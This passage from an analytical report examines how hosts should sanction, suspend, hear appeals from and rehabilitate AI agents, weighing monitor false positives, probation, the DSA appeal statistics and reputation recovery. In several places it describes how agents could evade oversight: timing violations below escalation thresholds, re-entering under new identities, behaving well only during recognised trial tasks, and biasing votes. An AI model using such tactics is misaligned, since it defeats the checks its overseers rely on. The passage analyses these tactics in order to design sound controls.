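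No agent triggered this ladder in Johnson's simulation, which ran 30 times for 500 rounds in each of two scenarios, with 10% or 20% of the agents malicious. Either the reputation system had already reduced the influence of bad agents enough, or the thresholds were too lenient. Switching the ladder off left the results unchanged, including the reported "sanction false positive rate" of 3.3% in the milder scenario and 6.8% in the harsher one, so these rates can't describe the ladder. A simulated knowledge base that accepted every entry without review had rates of 4.2% and 5.1%.

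### How ladders accumulate errors

If the false positive rate is 5% per round and errors are independent, an innocent agent has an 8% chance of collecting three or more violations in 20 rounds and an 88% chance in 100. If the host bans agents at their third violation and violations never expire, it will eventually ban almost every honest agent.

Three flags are also weaker evidence against an agent the longer the host has been watching. In the marketplace of 1,000 agents, suppose the same 20 agents break the rule every week. After ten weeks, about 31 agents have at least three flags, including the 20 violators. After a year, almost 500 agents do, and only 20 of them are violators.

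Penalties therefore need expiry to stay proportional, because without it they depend more and more on how long an agent has been around. The table shows the effect over 100 rounds of no longer counting violations after a certain time. The middle column is again based on independent errors at 5% per round. The last column is for a monitor that catches every violation and makes no false accusations.

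| Violations expire after | Chance that an innocent agent ever has three at once | Violations an agent can commit without ever having three at once |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 88% | 2 |
| 50 rounds | 79% | 4 |
| 20 rounds | 50% | 10 |
| 10 rounds | 23% | 20 |

Faster expiry protects innocent agents but lets offenders commit more violations before penalties escalate. Johnson argues that the 50-round window is wide enough to keep occasional faults from triggering escalation, but a wider window counts more faults and so makes a penalty more likely, unless the number of violations needed to trigger it also rises.

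A better monitor helps innocent agents without letting offenders get away with many more violations. If the false positive rate were 1% instead of 5%, an innocent agent would have only an 8% chance of collecting three violations in 100 rounds, even if violations never expired. If the host recorded a violation only when two independent checks agreed, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance would be about 0.2%. Expiry doesn't help an agent whose phrasing triggers the monitor every week, because a new false flag replaces each one that expires.

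The record should also account for how much an agent does. Suppose each listing has a 0.01% chance of a false flag. An agent that posts 1,000 listings a day will get about nine false violations in 90 days, while an equally honest agent that posts one a day will probably never get one. A limit on violations per 10,000 listings would treat the two agents alike, whereas a limit of three violations in 90 days would remove only the busier one.

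### When old violations stop counting

Social platforms have had to solve the same problem with human users. On YouTube, a channel's first violation usually leads only to a warning. The next brings a strike, which stops the channel from posting for a week. A second strike within 90 days stops it for two weeks, and a third may lead to permanent removal. Each strike expires 90 days after it is issued, and deleting the offending video does not remove the strike. YouTube can also remove a channel without warning for a single case of severe abuse.

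Under the 2019 rules announced in YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, each channel got one warning that did not reset after 90 days. A creator who made a mistake in 2019 and an unrelated one five years later would have received a strike for the second. In *An update to Community Guidelines warnings*, YouTube later allowed creators to clear a warning by taking a training course and not violating the same policy for 90 days. It also acknowledged that an unintentional strike could cost creators income.

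Facebook has more levels of penalty. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike for most violations brings a warning, and the second to sixth limit particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh blocks a user from creating content for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and later ones for 30. Under Meta's *Counting strikes*, all strikes expire after a year. For most violations, the company does not give strikes for content posted more than 90 days ago, and it may count several posts that it removes together as one strike. This last rule would be useful for AI agents, which can repeat one mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices.

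Meta made Facebook's penalty ladder more lenient in 2023. *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) explains that outside experts and civil rights auditors wanted more proportionality and more education. According to Meta's own analysis, quoted by Silicon Republic, most people respond well to a warning and an explanation, and severe penalties work better from the seventh strike. This may not carry over to AI agents, because an explanation helps only if it reaches the agent's prompt or an operator who acts on it.

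Once every 12 months, Facebook and Instagram users can also remove a first strike by completing a short exercise, unless the violation was among the most severe. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* reports that over 2.1 million Facebook users did so between January and April 2025. In a survey at the end of the exercise, nearly half of respondents said they had not known the rule, and over 35% chose "You misunderstood my post."

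Counting successful appeals can miss false sanctions when users have another way to clear them. The notice let users either appeal the warning or remove it by completing an exercise. On Facebook alone, more than 700,000 people completed the exercise and said that the platform had misunderstood them. Some of them were surely wrong, but a false strike removed this way never shows up as a successful appeal. A host that lets operators clear violations easily should still ask whether they dispute the violations, and check a sample of the disputed cases.

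These rules combine fixed expiry dates for violations with removal after good conduct. A fixed date is easy to understand, and an innocent agent knows when it will recover. But an offender also knows the date and can wait until it passes to offend again.

Gradual decay has no expiry date. If every violation loses 5% of its remaining weight each round, an innocent agent with a 5% false positive rate carries an average weight of 1, the same as if violations expired after 20 rounds. Recent violations count more than older ones, and the agent's position never changes suddenly just because time has passed. But an operator may find a score of 1.37 harder to interpret than "one violation, expires on 3 March".

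Removing a violation after good conduct seems fair because the agent has to show that it has changed. It is also the removal method most sensitive to a monitor's errors if every false flag restarts the clock. If the monitor falsely flags an innocent agent in 5% of rounds, the agent needs 13 rounds on average to achieve ten clean ones in a row, 36 to achieve 20, and 240 to achieve 50. YouTube's rule reduces this problem by counting only violations of the same policy. A host could also tolerate a few flags. An innocent agent has only an 8% chance of getting through 50 rounds without a flag, but a 76% chance of getting three or fewer.

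### How long probation should last

Probation keeps an agent's rights or pay reduced until it has built up a record of compliance. In Qazi's model of storage and computing networks, a provider that fails an audit goes to the first of n probation tiers. Each pass moves it up one tier, and after n passes in a row it returns to good standing. Any failure sends it back to the first tier.

A provider is therefore in good standing only if it passed its last n audits. An innocent provider does so with probability (1 − q₀)ⁿ. At a false positive rate of 5%, it spends 95% of its time in good standing if it needs one pass, 77% if it needs five, and 60% if it needs ten.

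Long probation can also weaken deterrence. Suppose all ten tiers pay the same low rate. A provider on the first tier gains nothing right away by passing an audit, because the second tier pays no more. Its income rises only after ten passes in a row. To keep such a provider honest, the network has to offer a much higher rate for good standing.

The table applies Qazi's formulas to the numerical example from the previous section, in which a provider on probation earned 13.5 per period and loss of standing had to provide half of the deterrence.

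| Passes needed | Time an innocent provider spends in good standing | Extra pay needed for good standing | Average pay of an honest provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10.5 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 77% | 15.9 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 60% | 26.5 | 29.4 |

Rewards should therefore recover early. Qazi shows that for a given lowest and highest rate, deterrence is strongest if full pay returns after the first passed audit. Any later tiers then pay the same full rate. A single probation tier can always match the deterrence of a longer ladder at the same cost or less. In the model, longer ladders are useful only under outside constraints, such as a cap on what providers on probation may earn.

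This seems to contradict Ostrom's findings. Her communities started with light penalties and increased them, whereas Qazi's network imposes the full penalty at the first failure and then quickly forgives. The two approaches differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about why agents break rules.

Qazi's providers know the rules, calculate their gains and losses, and all comply once the penalty is large enough. Every failed audit is then a false positive, so a provider's record is no evidence of its character. A warning would only weaken deterrence, since each provider could commit one violation without penalty every time its record cleared. A real marketplace may also contain agents like Anchor, which kept offending in the simulated town whatever the consequences. A long record of confirmed violations helps a host find and exclude such agents.

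The model also assumes that a provider can replace a confiscated stake immediately, so a full penalty for a first failure does no lasting damage. But a small operator may not have the money, and an operator that misunderstood a rule could lose its business over an error that a warning would have corrected. In both cases, the benefit of Ostrom's light first sanction outweighs the lost deterrence.

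For agents that respond to incentives, a good compromise is to impose the same deterrent penalty for every confirmed violation and restore full rights after one clean period. If the operator plausibly did not know the rule, the host can waive the first penalty. The agent's record would then determine how closely the host checks it, instead of how severely the host penalizes it. For example, a third flag could trigger a different kind of check or a human review, and the host would exclude the agent only if this confirmed the violations. An innocent agent with three false flags would lose some time but stay in the group.

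### Offending below the threshold

Any ladder with a threshold allows some violations below it, and a calculating agent can learn how many. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list threshold gaming and "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that designers should test for. Their own ladder may contain such a cycle. A warning costs nothing and expires by itself, so a firm could collude until it receives one, behave until it lapses and then collude again. The notices include the expiry date. In round 5, for example, a firm was notified that it was under review until round 11. The simulation's rules allow some random variation in timing, but this does not prevent the cycle if the notice states when the status ends.

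Hiding the expiry date would make violations harder to time, but would also leave innocent agents uncertain about when they will recover. It is better to make each violation unprofitable by itself. In the earlier example, with a gain of 4 and a detection gap of 0.45, a fine of 8.9 for every flag does this. Because the fine is the same in a quiet period as at any other time, agents gain nothing by waiting, and the ladder is no longer needed for deterrence.

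An agent can also stay below a threshold by committing a few large violations instead of many small ones. If the host counts a $10 fraud and a $10,000 fraud as one violation each, the larger fraud is much more attractive. Severity weights like Johnson's address this if the weight rises at least as fast as the gain.

Some harmful conduct never appears on a record. Johnson describes agents that follow every rule but bias the results by voting only when the outcome is likely to suit them. If many agents do this, each one's behaviour is correct and only the overall pattern is manipulative. An escalation ladder can't deal with this because there is no violation to count. The host has to look for patterns across agents or change the voting rules.

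### Returning under a new identity

Escalation also fails if a penalised agent can return under a new name with an empty record. According to Qazi, preventing this requires the cost of re-entry to be at least as large as the benefit of escaping probation. That cost includes setting up a new identity, the money lost through slashing or a new stake, and whatever the agent could have earned elsewhere while its old stake remains locked.

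Long probation makes this condition much harder to meet. In Qazi's example, escaping probation is worth 10 if one pass restores good standing, so the maximum stake of 10 is enough. With equal pay on all probation tiers, escaping is worth about 62 if the provider needs five passes and 166 if it needs ten. Even locking the old stake forever would add only 38, so these longer probations would also require a large fee for every new identity, including those of honest newcomers.

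These figures assume that a new identity starts in good standing. If every newcomer starts on probation, a penalised agent gains nothing by replacing its identity, but the rule also disadvantages honest newcomers, which is another reason to keep probation short. At a false positive rate of 5%, an honest newcomer reaches good standing after about one period if it needs one pass and after about 13 if it needs ten.

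Johnson's protocol similarly starts newcomers at the bottom, and it puts their entries in a separate queue for closer checking. But these measures limit only what each identity can do. Creating another agent costs almost nothing, and a thousand newcomers with the minimum voting weight could outvote established reviewers. Johnson therefore recommends limiting how fast anyone can create identities and charging operators for registration.

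Qazi's model avoids the problem by allowing only one identity per hardware device, which a network can check with a key built into the device. Software agents have no equivalent, since one computer can run many copies. Hosts can instead tie restrictions to the operator. YouTube similarly bars a user with a restricted channel from using, creating or acquiring another to get around the restriction, and a user who does so may lose all of their channels.

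A host that follows this example should still keep separate records for each agent. An operator with 100 agents and a false positive rate of 5% has an 88% chance of receiving three or more false flags in a single round, the same as one agent over 100 rounds. If the host combined the flags of an operator's agents, large operators would reach the top of the ladder almost immediately. The host should use the operator's identity to prevent a suspended agent from returning under a new name, but should not treat unrelated errors by the operator's agents as a pattern.

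## Suspension, appeal and reversal

Even a careful host will penalise some innocent agents. The host can correct a mistake only if somebody notices it, the evidence still exists, and nothing irreversible has been done. These conditions depend on choices the host makes before it imposes the penalty.

### Stopping the harm first

A host can usually stop an agent from doing harm long before it knows whether the agent broke a rule. If an agent in the marketplace seems to be taking buyers' money without delivering, the host can block its new sales and hold back its payouts within seconds. These are provisional measures, which prevent harm while the host investigates. The host can decide on the final penalty, such as a fine or exclusion, once it has the result.

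Keeping provisional suspensions separate from penalties lets the host act on weak evidence without punishing anyone. But a suspension still stops an innocent agent from trading, and it becomes a penalty if nobody ends it. It should therefore cover only the suspicious activity and lapse on a fixed date unless the host renews it. A suspended seller should still be able to deliver orders that buyers have already paid for.

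The host should delay anything it can't undo, such as destroying a stake, deleting an agent's memory or warning other marketplaces that the agent is a fraud. It can lock the stake instead, so that the operator can't withdraw it and the host can't spend it. The delay hardly weakens deterrence. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a fine collected 27 days late costs the offender only 0.7% less.

Evidence about AI agents disappears quickly, because an operator can change the model, edit the prompt and clear the memory in a few minutes. The host should save the agent's version, prompt, messages and tool calls as soon as it acts against the agent. It should also save the monitor's version and output. Otherwise, once the monitor is updated, nobody can check why it flagged the agent.

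The host also has to notify the operator, since the agent may not remember the sanction. Any appeal deadline should start when the operator receives the notice.

### Cancellable penalties

Some blockchains already delay their penalties. According to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*, the network slashes validators that sign contradictory votes, as Ethereum does. It calculates the loss immediately but waits 27 days before taking the money, and a governance proposal can cancel the slash during that time. A separate mechanism temporarily stops validators that commit serious offences from producing blocks, so the network does not need the slash to contain them.

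Polkadot lists three past cases of slashing, two of them from its sister network, Kusama. One operator had copied its signing keys while moving to a new server and never asked for the slash to be cancelled. Another had left a test machine running with copied keys, and the network's council refused its request. The third operator's software had crashed after several errors. The operator published a record of what happened so that engineers could comment, and the council cancelled the slash because it believed the operator was not at fault. Three cases are too few to show how often such decisions are right, but they suggest that good records help an innocent operator.

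A fixed delay can still be too short. In *Cancel Deferred Slash 7126*, a Kusama operator who signs as Will | Paradox blamed a slash on a software bug that made a restarted node cast a vote it no longer needed to. The slash appeared late, and the operator lost more time waiting for engineers to say whether a bug was responsible. The operator warned that a decision would probably not come in time. The archive lists the proposal as "Execution Failed" without giving a reason. A host can avoid this problem by pausing the delay when an operator appeals.

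Digital certificates, which an agent can use to prove its identity, offer another model for suspension. Under the internet standard RFC 5280 (2008), an issuer can revoke a certificate permanently or put it on hold. A held certificate appears on the same public list as revoked ones, so other parties should refuse it. The issuer can later restore the certificate by taking it off the list.

Certificate holds have long been part of the standard, but they have two weaknesses. Other parties learn that a hold has started or ended only when they next download the revocation list, so a suspended agent may keep trading for a while, and a cleared agent may stay locked out. Once a hold ends, the current list no longer shows it, which makes signatures from that period harder to judge. The industry's rules for public website certificates forbid holds. A host that uses holds for agents should publish changes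 quickly and keep a dated history.

### AgentCity's procedure after a freeze

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) sets out a detailed recovery procedure for AI agents. It proposes a blockchain economy in which agents with different owners divide up the work on shared projects, called missions. A program called the Guardian freezes an agent if the agent's output differs too much from its recent work, or if the agent makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages during one task.

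The freeze preserves the text the agent was working from, its tool calls and messages, any partial output and the score that triggered the alarm. The system stores a digital fingerprint of this record on the blockchain, so that anyone can detect a later change. A panel of at least five people then reviews the case. The rules exclude anyone linked to a participating agent. The panel can choose between four outcomes:

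| Decision | The task | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The agent starts it again | No penalty, and the freeze no longer counts towards escalation |
| Resume with amendment | The agent starts again with amended instructions | Loses 20 points of reputation on a scale of 0 to 1,000 |
| Reassign | The system looks for a replacement | Loses reputation and part of its stake |
| Terminate | The whole mission ends | Loses reputation and part of its stake |

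The second outcome can itself be a false sanction. Ruan and Zhang give the example of a panel that clarifies the task so that the agent deviates less. If the original instructions were unclear, the agent loses reputation for someone else's mistake. The penalty is small, but a host could easily drop it in such cases.

False freezes could be common. Ruan and Zhang expect a false positive rate of about 2.3% if the scores follow a normal distribution, which they have yet to confirm. If this rate applied independently to each step, 17% of ordinary eight-step tasks would trigger a freeze. The Guardian requires two scoring models to agree, which should lower this figure, but the size of the reduction depends on how often both models make the same mistake.

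Three freezes within 20 minutes stop the whole mission, although agents with a good reputation are allowed up to six. Freezes that the panel has classified as false don't count, but this helps only if the panel decides within 20 minutes. Some penalties bypass the panel. For example, an agent that misses a task's deadline automatically loses part of its stake, even if a network failure caused the delay.

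Ruan and Zhang have specified this procedure but not yet tested it. Their planned experiments use up to 1,000 agents and replace the human panel with fixed rules. They may show whether the system recovers from a freeze, but they can't test how well people would tell false freezes from justified ones.

### Appeals to other validators

*Proof of Useful Attestation* (Stefanović, 2026) lets the appellant's peers decide the appeal. The paper proposes a blockchain for signed statements, such as records of where an image came from. Validators earn reputation by processing valid statements, and a validator's voting weight is its stake multiplied by its reputation. A statistical test checks for validators that inflate their reputation with statements they arranged themselves. A validator slashed for this can appeal, and a majority of the validators that have not been slashed can reverse the decision.

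These judges understand the system, but they also compete with the appellant. If the slash stands, the appellant loses voting weight and the judges' relative weight grows. AgentCity's conflict-of-interest rule handles this better, though it requires outsiders with the time and expertise to review cases.

The right of appeal is also too narrow. It covers only reputation inflation, because the test for that is heuristic, but the test for validators that censor statements is statistical too and can produce similar errors.

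Stefanović expects appeals to be rare, with a target of less than 1% false positives per four-hour period. Whether they would be rare depends on what the 1% refers to. If it is the chance of any false slash in the whole network, there would be at most about one every 17 days. If it is the chance for each validator, a network of 100 could produce six a day. The system is still at the specification stage, and its simulations tested the cost of attacks, not the quality of appeal decisions.

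### Designing an appeal

**Who may appeal.** The operator should be able to appeal, since it bears the loss and can remember the case. The agent can file the appeal if it is able to, but the procedure should not depend on this. If a reviewer finds during an appeal a problem that also affected others, such as a phrase that triggers false flags, the host should reopen every penalty it caused, whether or not the operators appealed.

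A small deposit that the host refunds after a successful appeal can discourage hopeless appeals. Suppose the penalty is 20 and reviewers are right 90% of the time. A violator who appeals has a 10% chance of avoiding the penalty, worth 2 on average, and a 90% chance of losing its deposit. It therefore loses money on average if the deposit is above about 2.2. An innocent agent gains on average from appealing with any deposit below 180. A deposit of 3 would cost an innocent agent 0.3 on average, while a nonrefundable fee of 3 would cost it 3. Operators don't always know what their agents did, so the host should share its evidence before asking for a deposit. It should also keep the deposit low because some operators have little cash.

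While an appeal is pending, the host should usually postpone the fine but keep any restriction that prevents serious harm. A fraudulent agent could appeal just to gain another week of trading if appeals lifted every restriction, but if they lifted none, an innocent agent could serve its whole suspension before anyone looked at the case.

The person or program that made the original decision should not review the appeal. On Wikipedia, a blocked editor can normally still post an unblock request on their own talk page. The administrator who imposed the block should not decline the request, and by convention an administrator reviews only one request about the same block. The block stays in force during the review. Editors who misuse the talk page can lose access to it, but they can still appeal through a separate ticket system. A suspended AI agent or its operator similarly needs a way to appeal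 that stays open during the suspension.

In its guide, Wikipedia asks blocked editors to explain either why the block was wrong or why they will not repeat the conduct. This works well for editors who made a mistake, but an innocent editor may find it quicker to apologise than to argue. An AI agent may do the same, so a host should not treat its apology as proof that the penalty was right.

Using a different program as the reviewer may not be enough if it runs on the same model as the monitor, because it will probably flag the same harmless wording. If all 49 innocent agents flagged in the marketplace appeal, a reviewer that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the monitor's, clears about 44 of them. A copy of the monitor that repeats 60% of its false flags, as in the earlier example, clears only about 20, and the other 29 would probably lose again if they appealed to another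 copy. The host can reduce this risk by using a different model, hiding the first verdict from the reviewer and giving it different evidence, such as delivery records.

Appeal reviewers should decide the case afresh, instead of asking only whether the original decision was reasonable, because a monitor can have a reasonable basis for flagging an innocent agent. The host should also bear the burden of proof, since it holds most of the records. If the host has lost the evidence, the operator should win the appeal.

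The deadline for a review should depend on the length of the penalty. A review that takes a month can't shorten a one-week suspension, though it can still clear the agent's record. If the host misses the deadline, the penalty should lapse, but the host may need to extend a restriction on a dangerous tool.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Online platforms have tested many of these choices on human users under the European Union's Digital Services Act. A platform that restricts someone's content or account has to tell them why. According to TaskUs' *DSA Internal Complaint Handling System*, the notice should name the rule, describe how the user broke it and how the platform used automated tools, and include instructions for contesting the decision. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge.

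Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the platform to reverse a wrong decision without undue delay and give reasons for its answer. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not rely solely on automation. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), this seems to let staff oversee the process without examining every complaint. If so, one model could still review most of another's decisions, and an error that both models make might go uncorrected unless staff checked individual cases.

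Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body. Hughes (2026) notes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that these bodies must be impartial, independent, and free or nearly free to use. Their decisions do not bind the platforms.

The main figures come from three sources. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers both routes. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the work of one outside body from April 2025 to March 2026. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares several such bodies, including User Rights, where two of the authors work.

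| Decisions that users challenged | Period | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 165 million, through platforms' own complaint systems | First two years of the Act | 30% |
| Closed disputes at outside bodies about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | 52% |
| Cases in which User Rights reviewed the substance | 2025 | 72% |
| 2,907 cases in which Appeals Centre Europe saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |
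| Fewer than 150 of these, about account suspensions | June 2025 to March 2026 | 35% |

Some of these reversals did not correct a false sanction, because many users complained that a platform had failed to remove something harmful. Among the cases it could review, Appeals Centre Europe sided with users in 63% of these complaints and in 52% of complaints about content that a platform had removed.

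Missing evidence affects the results even more. In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, and Appeals Centre Europe decided for the user by default. Counting these cases would raise its reversal rate from 59% to 88%. The problem was worst for suspensions, where platforms sent the relevant content for fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible requests. Sometimes they said they could not find it or sent only the user's profile description. The 35% reversal rate therefore describes a small group of cases in which platforms still had the evidence and chose to share it, and may not be typical.

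Default decisions are supposed to give platforms a reason to cooperate, but they have little effect if a platform can ignore them. Eder and colleagues report that people who complained to User Rights got what they wanted in 69% of cases about TikTok but in under 7% of cases about Meta's platforms. A host that uses outside reviewers for AI agents should therefore agree in advance to carry out the reviewers' decisions, perhaps by letting them release a locked stake directly.

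Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which would be far too slow for most agents. In one case, a Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech in March 2025, but the reviewers did not receive the post until May. They found that it did not break the rule, and TikTok accepted their decision.

Platforms can resolve many cases sooner by rechecking their own decisions. At User Rights, 35.8% of completed cases ended because the platform corrected its decision after receiving the complaint. A platform that hosts AI agents could recheck its decisions within hours and send only the remaining cases to an outside reviewer.

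### Why reversal rates do not measure errors

A platform's reversal rate covers only the decisions that users choose to challenge, so a 30% rate does not mean that 30% of all its decisions are wrong. People who know they are innocent may be more likely to appeal, but others may not have seen the notice or may think an appeal is pointless. Reviewers' mistakes also affect the rate.

Suppose the marketplace penalises all 67 agents that its monitor flagged, 49 of which are innocent. If 60% of the innocent agents appeal and reviewers are right 90% of the time, about 26 are cleared. Of the other 23, about 20 never appealed and about 3 lost their appeals. The reversal rate also depends on how many of the 18 violators appeal.

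| Innocent agents that appeal | Violators that appeal | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 34.8 | 27.0 | 78% |
| 60% | 100% | 47.4 | 28.3 | 60% |
| 10% | 100% | 22.9 | 6.2 | 27% |

In all three cases, 73% of the penalties are false. The host in the last row has cleared only four or five of the 49 innocent agents, but it might conclude from its low reversal rate that it is doing well. If reviewers instead examined a random sample of penalties, they would reverse about 69%, which is much closer to the true 73%.

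### Reviewing every severe penalty

A host can also review penalties without waiting for an appeal. Reviewing all 67 would clear about 44 innocent agents instead of 26, but it would also clear about two violators.

Whether reviewing every case is worth the money depends on the penalty. Suppose a review costs $10. In the first row of the table, the host pays for about 35 reviews. Reviewing every case would cost about $320 more and clear about 18 more innocent agents. If each would otherwise lose $300 from a week's suspension, the extra reviews prevent about $5,300 of harm. If each would lose only $10 because the host held one listing for a day, they prevent about $180, which is less than they cost. The host should therefore review suspensions and exclusions automatically, ideally before they take effect, and review mild measures only on appeal.

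An automatic review still leaves about five innocent agents penalised, so operators should be able to appeal afterwards. If they appeal 60% of these penalties to a different and equally accurate reviewer, about two innocent agents remain penalised.

Correcting false penalties also widens the range of penalties the host can set. With the appeals in the first row, the chance that a penalty stands falls from 5% to 2.3% for an innocent agent and from 90% to 87.3% for a violator. The gap between the two stays at 85 percentage points, so the smallest penalty that deters does not change, but the largest penalty that honest agents will accept becomes more than twice as large. With automatic review of every case, the largest acceptable penalty would be ten times as large, while the smallest deterrent penalty would rise by about 6%. These figures assume that a cleared agent gets back everything it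 lost.

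## Restoring reputation, collateral and access

Cancelling a sanction prevents further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done. Suppose the marketplace suspends an honest selling agent, confiscates its $500 stake and lowers its reputation score. Its customers move to other sellers, two other marketplaces copy the verdict, and some buyers' agents save notes to avoid the agent. If a reviewer clears the agent a week later, the host has at least five things to repair.

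| What the sanction affected | What the host should do | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation score | Remove the entry and recompute the score | Good ratings the agent would have earned in the meantime |
| Collateral | Return the stake with interest | Deals the operator could not make without the money |
| Permissions | Reopen tools, channels and review rights | Roles that other agents have since filled |
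| Work | Reopen unfinished orders and pay for lost income | Customers who have settled on another seller |
| Copies of the verdict | Notify everyone who received it | Copies the host does not know about |

A false sanction can also lead to further penalties. In Ruan and Zhang's blockchain economy, a false freeze could make an agent miss a deadline and lose part of its stake, even if a panel later clears it. Where fines rise with each offence, a false first fine makes the next, justified one larger, and the host should refund the difference. Other agents' records may need correcting too. In Johnson's knowledge base, reviewers lose reputation when they vote against the final decision. If a wrongly rejected entry is later reinstated, the reviewers who voted for it should get their reputation back.

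The host can share a link to the agent's current status instead of sending out copies, so that a reversal changes what everyone with the link sees. If another marketplace needs its own copy, the host can set an expiry date on it, after which the marketplace has to request a new one.

### How a false sanction lowers a score

Many reputation systems count good and bad outcomes. *Beta reputation*, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, stores two numbers for each agent, α and β, which usually start at 1. Good outcomes add to α and bad ones add to β. The score, α/(α + β), estimates the probability that the agent's next outcome will be good. Johnson's protocol uses this score, and a sanction adds to the agent's β.

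An agent with 18 good outcomes and no bad ones has α = 19 and β = 1, which gives a score of 0.95. If it receives a false sanction of weight 5, β rises to 6 and the score falls to 19/25, or 0.76. Each clean interaction then adds 1 to α. To get back to 0.95, the agent needs n clean interactions such that

(19 + n)/(25 + n) = 0.95,

which gives n = 95. A reversal that deletes the entry returns β to 1 and the score to 0.95 at once.

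Even after 95 clean interactions, the agent's score is lower than the 114/115, or 0.99, it would have reached without the sanction. A host that reverses a sanction late should therefore recompute the score from all the remaining entries instead of resetting it to its old value.

The figure of 95 is also correct only if the monitor makes no more mistakes. If it falsely records a bad outcome (weight 1) in 5% of interactions, the agent's score will be about 0.91 after 95 interactions and 0.94 after 500.

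Starting again under a new name would be much quicker for the agent. A new identity has a score of 0.5 and needs only 18 clean interactions to reach 0.95. A false sanction that nobody reverses therefore gives even an honest operator a reason to abandon its agent's identity, unless the host places other restrictions on newcomers.

### Why decay does not repair the score

Old evidence usually loses weight over time, but this does not help an inactive agent recover under Johnson's protocol, which shrinks α and β by the same factor and so leaves the score unchanged. Johnson's simulation discounts both by 1% per round, so they halve after about 69 rounds. The agent then has α = 9.5 and β = 3, and its score is still 0.76.

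Decay does make new evidence count for more. After those 69 rounds, the agent needs 48 clean interactions to return to 0.95, about half as many as before. But a second false sanction of weight 5 would also lower the score further, to 0.54 instead of 0.63.

If β alone decayed, the agent could recover without doing anything. At 1% decay per round, its score would return to 0.95 after about 179 rounds. A violator could also recover by waiting, without proving good conduct.

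Decay also affects how the host should remove a false sanction from an agent's score. After 69 rounds, the sanction's original 5 points have decayed to 2.5 of the 3 points in β, so subtracting 5 would make β negative. The safest method is to recompute the score from the agent's history without the false entry, which here gives α = 9.5, β = 0.5 and a score of 0.95. The log should keep the entry, marked as reversed, so that others can check the correction.

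### The exclusion trap

An agent with a low score usually gets less work, and so fewer chances to improve its score. Suppose an agent gets ten jobs a week with a score of 0.95 but only one a week with a score of 0.76. If it keeps getting one job a week until its score is back to 0.95, the 95 clean jobs it needs will take almost two years instead of ten weeks. If buyers refuse any agent below 0.80, it will never recover, although five clean jobs would bring its score to 0.80.

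This is the *exclusion trap*, in which a low score keeps the agent from getting the work it needs to show that it is reliable. Without that evidence, the host can't see that the score is wrong.

Current designs contain parts of the trap. Johnson's agents need a minimum score to review entries, and reviewing is one way to gain reputation. Ruan and Zhang assign tasks partly by reputation, and see it as an advantage that underperforming agents lose work even if the human adjudicators do nothing. An innocent agent with a low score would also lose work without anyone deciding that it should.

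A quick reversal frees the agent by restoring its score, but many false sanctions are never reversed. In the earlier marketplace example, 23 of the 49 innocent agents were still under a penalty after appeals. The host needs other remedies for these agents, but dishonest agents can exploit each remedy.

### Deletion, guaranteed work and trial tasks

Deleting entries is the most complete remedy, so violators will try to get true entries deleted. On eBay, a seller who has resolved a complaint can ask the buyer to revise a negative rating (Binmad and Li, 2017, *Improving the Efficiency of an Online Marketplace by Incorporating Forgiveness Mechanism*). This helps honest sellers correct misunderstandings, but a dishonest seller could pay or pressure buyers to change accurate ratings. A host can reduce this risk by deleting an entry only if a reviewer finds it was wrong, and by showing separately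 how many ratings an agent's customers have withdrawn.

Another remedy is to guarantee every agent a minimum share of work. With one job a week, the agent at 0.76 would pass the 0.80 threshold after five weeks. If it then got ten jobs a week, it would reach 0.95 nine weeks later. But if all 67 agents that the monitor flagged received one job a week, 18 of those weekly jobs would go to agents that had broken the rule. An operator could also register many agents to collect more guaranteed jobs.

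The host should therefore limit the guarantee to one per operator and to small jobs, and withhold payment until the buyer confirms delivery. Small jobs should also add little to the score. Otherwise, an agent could complete many small jobs honestly and then use its restored score to commit one large fraud.

Under a rule by Griffiths, which Binmad and Li describe, buyers hire a distrusted agent only if no trusted agent can do the job, and then choose the one they trust most. This helps an innocent agent with a rare skill, but not one with trusted competitors. The rule could also reward a group of dishonest agents for driving out every trusted competitor with false reports.

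Trial tasks carry less risk for buyers. The host gives the agent jobs whose answers the host already knows, and counts the results towards the agent's score. A dishonest operator could switch to a better model for the trial, or its agent could recognise the trial and behave well until it is over. Mixing trial tasks with real ones makes both harder. The tasks should also give the agent a chance to commit the alleged violation, because summarising documents correctly, for example, is little evidence that an agent doesn't sell fakes.

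### Recovery after a cooldown

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets flagged agents recover without an appeal. Several agents answer the same question, and the system combines their answers, giving more weight to agents with a good record. If a detector flags an agent's answer, the agent has almost no influence for at least the next three tasks. But it still answers, and the system still scores its answers, so the agent avoids the exclusion trap.

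An answer counts towards recovery if the detector does not flag it and its quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is no more than 0.05 below the median. After three such answers in a row, each further one reduces the system's three records of suspicion by an extra 10% to 25%. A weaker answer restarts the count. An unreadable answer doesn't restart the count or lower suspicion, so an agent can't recover by submitting nonsense.

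MiniRep's formulas imply that after one false flag, an agent with an otherwise clean record leaves the cooldown with only about 2% of the weight of an identical agent that was never flagged. If its answers are good and raise no suspicion, it has more than half of the unflagged agent's weight after six more tasks. Without the extra reduction, this would take 17 tasks.

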